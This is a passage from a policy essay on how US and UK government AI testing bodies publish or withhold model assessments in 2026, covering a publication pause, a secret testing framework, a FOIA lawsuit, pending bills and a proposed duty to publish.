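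Huston offered no argument for a pause, but the reported concerns suggest one. Suppose CAISI had published scores of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 for five American models on a hacking test, and the developers of the two highest-scoring models had delayed their releases for a government review. Readers could have guessed that the classified threshold lay between 60 and 70, and a developer who wanted to avoid the review could have aimed for a score just below it. CAISI's public scores might also have contradicted the NSA's judgement of the same model. A report published before the trusted partners had repaired their systems would have alerted attackers. Hickok, a critic of the order, accepts that a secret benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

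These are good reasons to delay publishing cyber results for unreleased American models. They are weaker for models already on sale, which attackers can test. They also justify a short pause better than a lasting policy, since the agencies needed to have the new process ready by 1 August.

### What stopped and what continued

If the pause ever covered all of CAISI's model reports, it ended within six weeks. On 17 July CAISI (2026) released an assessment of Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2, and the joint UK AISI / CAISI assessment of Kimi K3 followed six days later. On 17 September CAISI published an assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which reports Anthropic's own tests, mentions CAISI's assessment. In early December NIST listed no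 other model assessments since June. During those months CAISI also published guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and the November draft on uplift studies.

CAISI's reporting on Chinese models sped up after the reported halt. It had evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking in November and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It then published three assessments in two months.

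CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the full 21-page report, illustrates how much the centre could still publish. CAISI found the model's cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building exploits without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried could hijack it when it worked as an agent. CAISI kept the biological questions and the hijacking test private.

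The report also gives American models' scores by name. On the ExploitBench hacking test, Mythos Preview earned 57.2 percent of the available points, GPT-5.5 40.7 percent and Opus 4.8 38.1 percent, compared with 21.4 percent for GLM-5.2. CAISI tested the American models with their outer filters switched off. It published these results five weeks after the reported halt, and they included a version of the model that had reportedly caused so much concern, so officials evidently did not think such scores were too dangerous to publish.

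This makes it more puzzling that the Kimi K3 assessment did not name the American models, which scored 76 percent on the same benchmark, well above Mythos Preview. That score may have come from a newer model or from combining the best results of several. Either way, CAISI had no general rule against naming American models.

NIST has listed no assessment devoted to an American model since June. That may not be much of a change, because CAISI had published few before. The last one listed is from December 2024, when the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing.

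There was little public reporting on American models to begin with, which weakens Hickok's accusation that the administration is "dismantling existing public reporting infrastructures". A better objection is that CAISI apparently lost the freedom to decide for itself whether to publish. If it had discovered in June that a model already on sale posed an urgent danger to hospitals, it would presumably have needed White House approval to warn them publicly.

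However, CAISI's GLM-5.2 report has no section on Chinese propaganda and censorship, which CAISI had measured in its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek. In a letter of 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), Khanna pointed out that the administration's own AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to study this subject and publish its evaluations "as appropriate". He asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. He also asked the Commerce Department to justify the block on assessment reports and the reported removal of documents about CAISI's testing agreements.

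Fear of cyber-attacks or biological weapons can't explain this omission, since knowing that a chatbot repeats the Chinese Communist Party's line wouldn't help anyone carry out an attack. CAISI may have dropped the subject to finish its reports sooner, or officials may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, but the omission alone doesn't show which.

### The withheld testing rules

A separate dispute concerns the voluntary framework, which contains rules for testing but no results for any model. Officials finished it at the end of July and went over it with companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported, citing three sources, that the White House did not plan to release it and that only participating companies would get the details.

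Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reports two defences of the secrecy: national security, and the fact that the framework was still evolving. Officials were considering, for instance, whether to extend it to open-weight models. Some people in the industry felt they had received little guidance on how the framework would work, while others thought this natural for rules that had to change with the technology. The second defence has some merit, because a company that reorganised its releases around an early version might soon have to do so again. But an agency can publish provisional rules as a draft, as NIST did with its guidance on uplift.

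Several critics came from circles that usually favour light regulation or a hard line on China. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Chris McGuire, who studies China and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision "baffling", according to Fortune (2026), and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Chilson's distinction is useful because a developer could exploit a published threshold, but naming the official who hears appeals would not help anyone attack a network.

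The day before the meeting, the five senators had asked for roughly this division. They wanted an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary, on the standards for restricting a model, the legal authority for doing so and the agencies responsible. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking and how a company could contest a decision. They worried most that customers who can't predict when the government will cut off an American model may choose a Chinese one. As evidence, they noted that a Chinese developer's share price had roughly doubled after the Anthropic suspension. The rise may have had other causes, but a business that had just lost a model for 18 days would have good reason to look for a second supplier.

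On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies, 28 organisations in all, wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework. The signatories ranged from the liberal Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions, but wanted to see the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies disadvantaged smaller and open-source developers. In October, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators were asking how much the industry had influenced the framework.

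### The lawsuit

The nonprofit group Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department. Allen (2026) explains the group's reasons in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, arguing that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products and which customers could use them, with no oversight from Congress or the public. Protect Democracy (2026) asked the court to order a full search by 15 September and the release of all non-exempt records by 30 September, with an index justifying anything the government withheld.

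The White House science office soon released 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found that almost nothing in them was legible except the names of two officials involved in the discussions. The group's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that secret rules were "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes.

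In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the terms on which AI companies join the clearinghouse, the identity of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the arrangement. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October the administration told the group that all 30 records it had found were exempt. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index.

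| Record | Pages | Government's grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privilege |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | Privilege |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

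"Privilege" here covers communications with the president, internal deliberations and legal advice.

The government has a strong case for withholding the 28 messages. It compiled the names of the trusted partners from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence, and publishing the names would show foreign spies which organisations had access to a powerful unreleased model.

The government's case for withholding the whole framework is weaker. It said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", which may well be true of any passage that describes the threshold or the tests. But it also said it could not separate out any part for release, which is hard to believe because Trump had already published the programme's outline in the order. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, told Mitchell that final agency decisions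 like this one are "textbook public records". His argument is stronger against the government's claim that its deliberations are privileged than against its claim about national security.

On legal authority, the government pointed only to the draft order, which dates from nine days before Trump signed the final version. It listed no record of the terms for joining the clearinghouse, so outsiders still don't know what companies agree to when they join. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions in early November, and no ruling or release of the framework was known by early December.

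### British practice in the same months

UK AISI published hacking results for named American models both before and after the reported halt. In May it reported that GPT-5.5 had solved 71.4 percent of its hardest short tasks and Mythos 68.6 percent, according to Digital Today. GPT-5.5 also took over a simulated company network in two of ten attempts, while no model could break through a simulation of industrial control systems. In July the institute compared open-weight models with closed ones. On 1 December it named GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in its report on the Zero Energy range. NIST's list has no comparable report on either Astra model, so an American hospital looking for a government assessment of what they could do to a network had to use the British report.

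The contrast shows that a government can publish such results in enough detail to warn defenders without revealing a working attack. It also shows that the United States could protect little by withholding its results while Britain published. Foreign governments and criminals could read about GPT-5.5 in May, regardless of what CAISI did in June. They could also use British scores to guess at the American threshold, which weakens one of the better arguments for pausing CAISI's reports.

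But the British reports don't prove that publication is safe, because nobody can count the attacks they encouraged or helped to prevent. AISI also has no part in applying a classified threshold, so it has less reason than its American counterpart to worry that its scores will conflict with a secret decision by another government agency.

Britain was not more open on every subject. AISI has been reserved about biology, whereas CAISI's GLM-5.2 report compared how readily named models answered sensitive biological questions. Neither government has disclosed the full extent of what it withheld, so readers can't tell from the number of published reports which one withheld more.

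How openly Britain publishes assessments also depends partly on the US government. In September, the White House made a short-lived request that American companies hold new models back from AISI. The request could have delayed British reports without any change in British policy.

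## Who should decide what is published

No American law specifies who may stop CAISI, the US testing centre, from publishing an assessment. Officials could therefore pause its reports in June 2026, and let it resume in July with assessments of Chinese models, without asking Congress or giving a public reason. A statute could require publication, but a director who can be dismissed without notice may not insist on it, and an understaffed centre may never finish the report. In practice, publication depends on the centre's legal basis, its budget and the people its director answers to.

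### CAISSI and the White House

CAISSI belongs to the Commerce Department, but the White House has been taking over more of its management. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes an October plan for three senior CAISSI officials to report to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press described the new reporting line as informal.

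The centre also lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns left in April, within days of starting. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising Burns had once worked for Anthropic. The Brennan Center recounts that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, during a dispute over how the military could use its models. A testing body should worry about its director's ties to a company it tests, but many people who know frontier models well have worked for a developer, and the White House could have checked Burns's work history before Burns started.

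Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July after three months. Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason and promised a new director within weeks. The post was still vacant in November, according to the Associated Press report on ABC News. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST only in June, was also running the centre. An acting director with another full-time job is poorly placed to argue with the White House about a report.

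Critics worry about the centre's independence. Cairncross is reportedly one of the officials who ordered the June pause, so he would be supervising people whose reports he had already stopped. Outsiders can also influence this White House. The Brennan Center cites press reports that the investor David Sacks helped persuade Trump to delay Executive Order 14409 in May, two months after Sacks left his White House post. Sacks dropped his opposition once the administration shortened the proposed review period.

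Others hope that closeness to the president will bring the centre influence and money, both of which it lacks. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that CAISI had only a marginal role when its parent, the Commerce Department, restricted Anthropic's models in June. Kratsios told legislators that CAISI would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, and he may press harder for them if its staff report to him. In November its budget was still $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

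Both sides may be right, because they are thinking of different parts of the centre's work. Its staff need to be present when the president's officials decide whether to restrict a model, so that they can advise them. They also need to be able to contradict those officials when telling the public what a model can do. The centre could brief the White House every day while someone outside the White House decides what it publishes.

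### What protects the British institute

AISI, now part of the Cabinet Office, has no founding statute either, but its position inside a ministry gives it some protection. Its staff are civil servants who stay when governments change, and its minister has to answer questions in Parliament. It has published test results under three prime ministers. It can also work with the National Cyber Security Centre on sensitive tests, which would be harder for a body outside government. Its larger budget helps too, since few testers could spend five months building one practice network.

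None of this gives AISI a right to publish. Ministers changed its name and narrowed its remit in February 2025 without a vote in Parliament, and they could tell it to stop publishing in the same way. The Freedom of Information Act lets people request its records, but has exemptions for national security and commercial interests. AISI's openness depends on a policy that successive ministers have supported, and a minister who disliked a report could drop that policy.

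A British AI bill could give AISI a firmer legal basis. A parliamentary committee called for such a bill in September 2026, but Business Quarter reported in December that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted international principles to come first. AISI is therefore unlikely to get a statute soon.

### Six possible deciders

Anyone who decides what to publish also has interests of their own, and these affect what the public gets to read.

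| Decider | Would tend to publish | Would tend to withhold | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing body | Methods and striking results | Findings that could cost it access, and its own mistakes | Its staff want other researchers' respect but need the developers' next models |
| Minister | Results that support government policy | Results that embarrass the government | Ministers answer to voters and the press |
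| Intelligence agency | Warnings about foreign threats | Most details, and flaws it could use itself | A leak does it more harm than an unpublished warning |
| Panel with cleared outsiders | Conclusions | Methods | Its members need the trust of both scientists and officials |
| Court | Existing records that no exemption covers | Records that officials credibly call secret | Judges apply disclosure law and seldom overrule experts on security |
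| Developer | Scores that help sales | Weak safeguards and trade secrets | It has products to sell |

The testers know best which details are dangerous and which limitations readers need to know, so they should write the report and make the first decision on what to publish. But a tester without a legal right to examine models has a reason to be lenient with the companies that provide access.

Ministers have a better claim to make the final decision in an emergency, because voters can remove them, but they are less reliable in ordinary cases. In 2025, for instance, Commerce Department leaders left CAISI's first results on DeepSeek unpublished for months.

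American intelligence officials gained influence over AI policy in 2026. The NSA's director already decides which models count as covered frontier models. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" that also includes the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Intelligence agencies may know what foreign attackers can already do, which is useful for judging whether a report would help those attackers. But the NSA also spies on foreign networks, so it may prefer that a flaw stay unfixed. Testers can consult intelligence agencies without giving them control over publication. For example, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is also part of an intelligence agency, helped review the design of AISI's hardest cyber range, and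 AISI still published the results.

A panel could include scientists with security clearances who work for neither the government nor a developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many industries already rely on independent auditors who examine confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders can trust. The American biosecurity board that reviewed the bird flu papers in 2011 and 2012 worked similarly, though it only gave advice. It took about three months to reverse its first recommendation, which is too slow for an urgent cyber warning. A government can also influence a panel by choosing its members or withdrawing a critic's clearance.

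Courts are slower still. Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the secret testing framework had produced no ruling on the government's exemptions by early November. Under disclosure law, a judge can read withheld records in private and order officials to release them, but can't order a testing centre to write a new report. The lawsuit did get the government to list its grounds for withholding each record, so courts can make officials justify secrecy even when they are too slow to get a warning out.

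Developers should be able to check a draft assessment but not veto it, because the assessment most useful to customers may also reduce the developer's sales.

### Bills before Congress

In August 2026 five Democratic senators wrote that the government needs a statute to evaluate frontier models properly (Senator Schiff's office). Members of Congress had already drafted several bills for this, but they would do more to secure the centre's existence than to make it publish its assessments.

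The most detailed plan for the centre is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a US House of Representatives discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It is dated 2 June, the day Trump signed his executive order. It would establish CAISI by law and authorise $100 million a year, ten times the current budget, for three years, although Congress would still have to provide the money in separate spending bills. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, who could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The section creating the centre would expire after three years.

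The draft would require CAISI to evaluate both American and foreign AI systems, but would not require it to publish the results for each model. CAISI would have to publish periodic summaries of private auditors' findings across the industry, with whatever redactions the director thought necessary. The auditors' own reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests.

Another clause could make publication harder than it is now by barring CAISI from releasing information a company provided unless that company consents. A company that lends CAISI an unreleased model could argue that the test results are derived from information it provided. A court might disagree, but a cautious director would probably ask for permission, which would give the company something close to a veto. Congress could prevent this by stating that the clause doesn't cover CAISI's own findings.

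A Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, takes a similar approach. It would formally establish CAISI within NIST to develop voluntary standards, benchmarks and evaluations (Office of Senator Young, 2026). According to PolicyRisk, the centre would publish standards, metrics, tests and tools, and protect confidential information that companies volunteer. The bill would therefore mostly require the centre to publish methods. An earlier version passed the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024 but was left out of that year's defence bill because a few Republican senators objected, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). One of them, Ted Cruz, now chairs the committee. In June, the House Science Committee produced its own text for an AI centre, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026).

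In July, Obernolte and Trahan went on to introduce the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. It would place the main duties to publish on companies. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it would have to publish the results of its catastrophic risk assessments. Large developers would also have to hire an outside auditor every year, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer could redact trade secrets, security details and anything that threatened public safety, but would have to describe and justify each redaction. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

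A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would oversee these rules, but the bill is unclear about what this official would see. The redaction clause requires developers to send an unredacted copy of each publication, while under the audit clause the Under Secretary receives only the redacted report. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A finding that a model could help a gang shut down one small hospital might therefore fall outside the duty to publish, even though the hospital would want to know about it.

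BillTrack50 notes that the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would override some state AI laws. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation assessed the bill in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

Anthropic circulated its own draft legislation, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web reported that month that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That might make some of the government's evidence public, but only in extreme cases. Evaluators would not need a licence, so a company could choose a lenient one and advertise the result. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that its wording on overriding state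 laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

None of these bills and drafts had become law by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with no known vote. But the politics may be shifting. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded a group in November to promote bipartisan AI safety laws.

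### The clearinghouse proposal

The Federation of American Scientists would rely on private auditors instead of a government tester. In its September proposal, Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for Congress to shield an agency from political pressure. They want a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors and assign one to each developer, using fees from companies that choose to join.

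Neutral assignment would stop a developer from hiring the auditor most likely to approve its model. It would also let an auditor criticise one company without fear of losing the next contract. But joining is voluntary, so a company that expected a bad result could stay out. None of the proposal's four main recommendations would require publication, and a hospital would gain little from an independent audit if only the developer and a government office received the report. Congress would have to create the clearinghouse, and could add a duty to publish when it did so.

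### Testing a duty to publish

The FRONTIER Act's rule on redactions could also apply to the government. For example, Congress could require CAISI to publish a summary of its tests within 30 days of a frontier model's release. If officials withheld anything the law normally required, they would have to give written reasons, and a panel of outsiders with security clearances would review those reasons within two weeks.

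The law would need to specify what a summary must contain, or officials could meet the deadline with a single sentence. As a starting point, *Audit Cards* (2025) lists six things that readers need to know about an evaluation: who did it, what it covered, how it worked, what access the testers had, what protected the process from interference, and who reviewed it. Most of the reports it examined left out important context, such as the evaluators' conflicts of interest. The summary would include these six things and the main results, with and without safeguards.

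If a new American model took over a well-protected practice network in nine of ten attempts and outscored specialists on a private biology test, CAISI would publish the cyber result with its limitations and withhold the attack route. The panel could approve that within a day.

The biology result is harder to handle, because withholding the score for this model alone would hint at what the score was. The law could instead require the same limited entry for every model, stating that CAISSI had tested it and given the full results to the developer and the health authorities. The panel would see the score and check that both had received it. The public would learn less than from the cyber result, but couldn't infer anything about the score from its absence.

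Suppose a White House official then asks to delay the cyber result because power companies need three more weeks to install patches. That is a good reason with an end date, so the panel could agree to publication on day 51 and refuse an open-ended delay. If the official were really worried about the developer's share price, they would have to invent a security reason and defend it to people who could read the evidence.

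This rule would have changed two past decisions. A summary of CAISI's tests on DeepSeek-R1 would have been due in February 2025, about seven months before the centre published its first DeepSeek evaluation. In June 2026, officials would have had to justify withholding each model's results and could not have paused all reports with one instruction.

The rule would still have weaknesses. CAISI could avoid writing an awkward summary by not testing the model, so the law should also make it list the frontier models it has not tested. Developers might refuse access if they knew the results would become public. The list could name those that refused, but only a legal right to test would solve the problem. A president could also classify the summary, though the written reasons would still give Congress and the courts something specific to challenge.

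The cost would be modest. If CAISSI covered 20 models a year and each summary took two people two weeks, that would be 80 person-weeks, or slightly less than two full-time jobs. The panel would cost extra, and its members would need to be available at short notice. The centre could probably afford to write the summaries on its present budget, but it would need more money to test that many models well.
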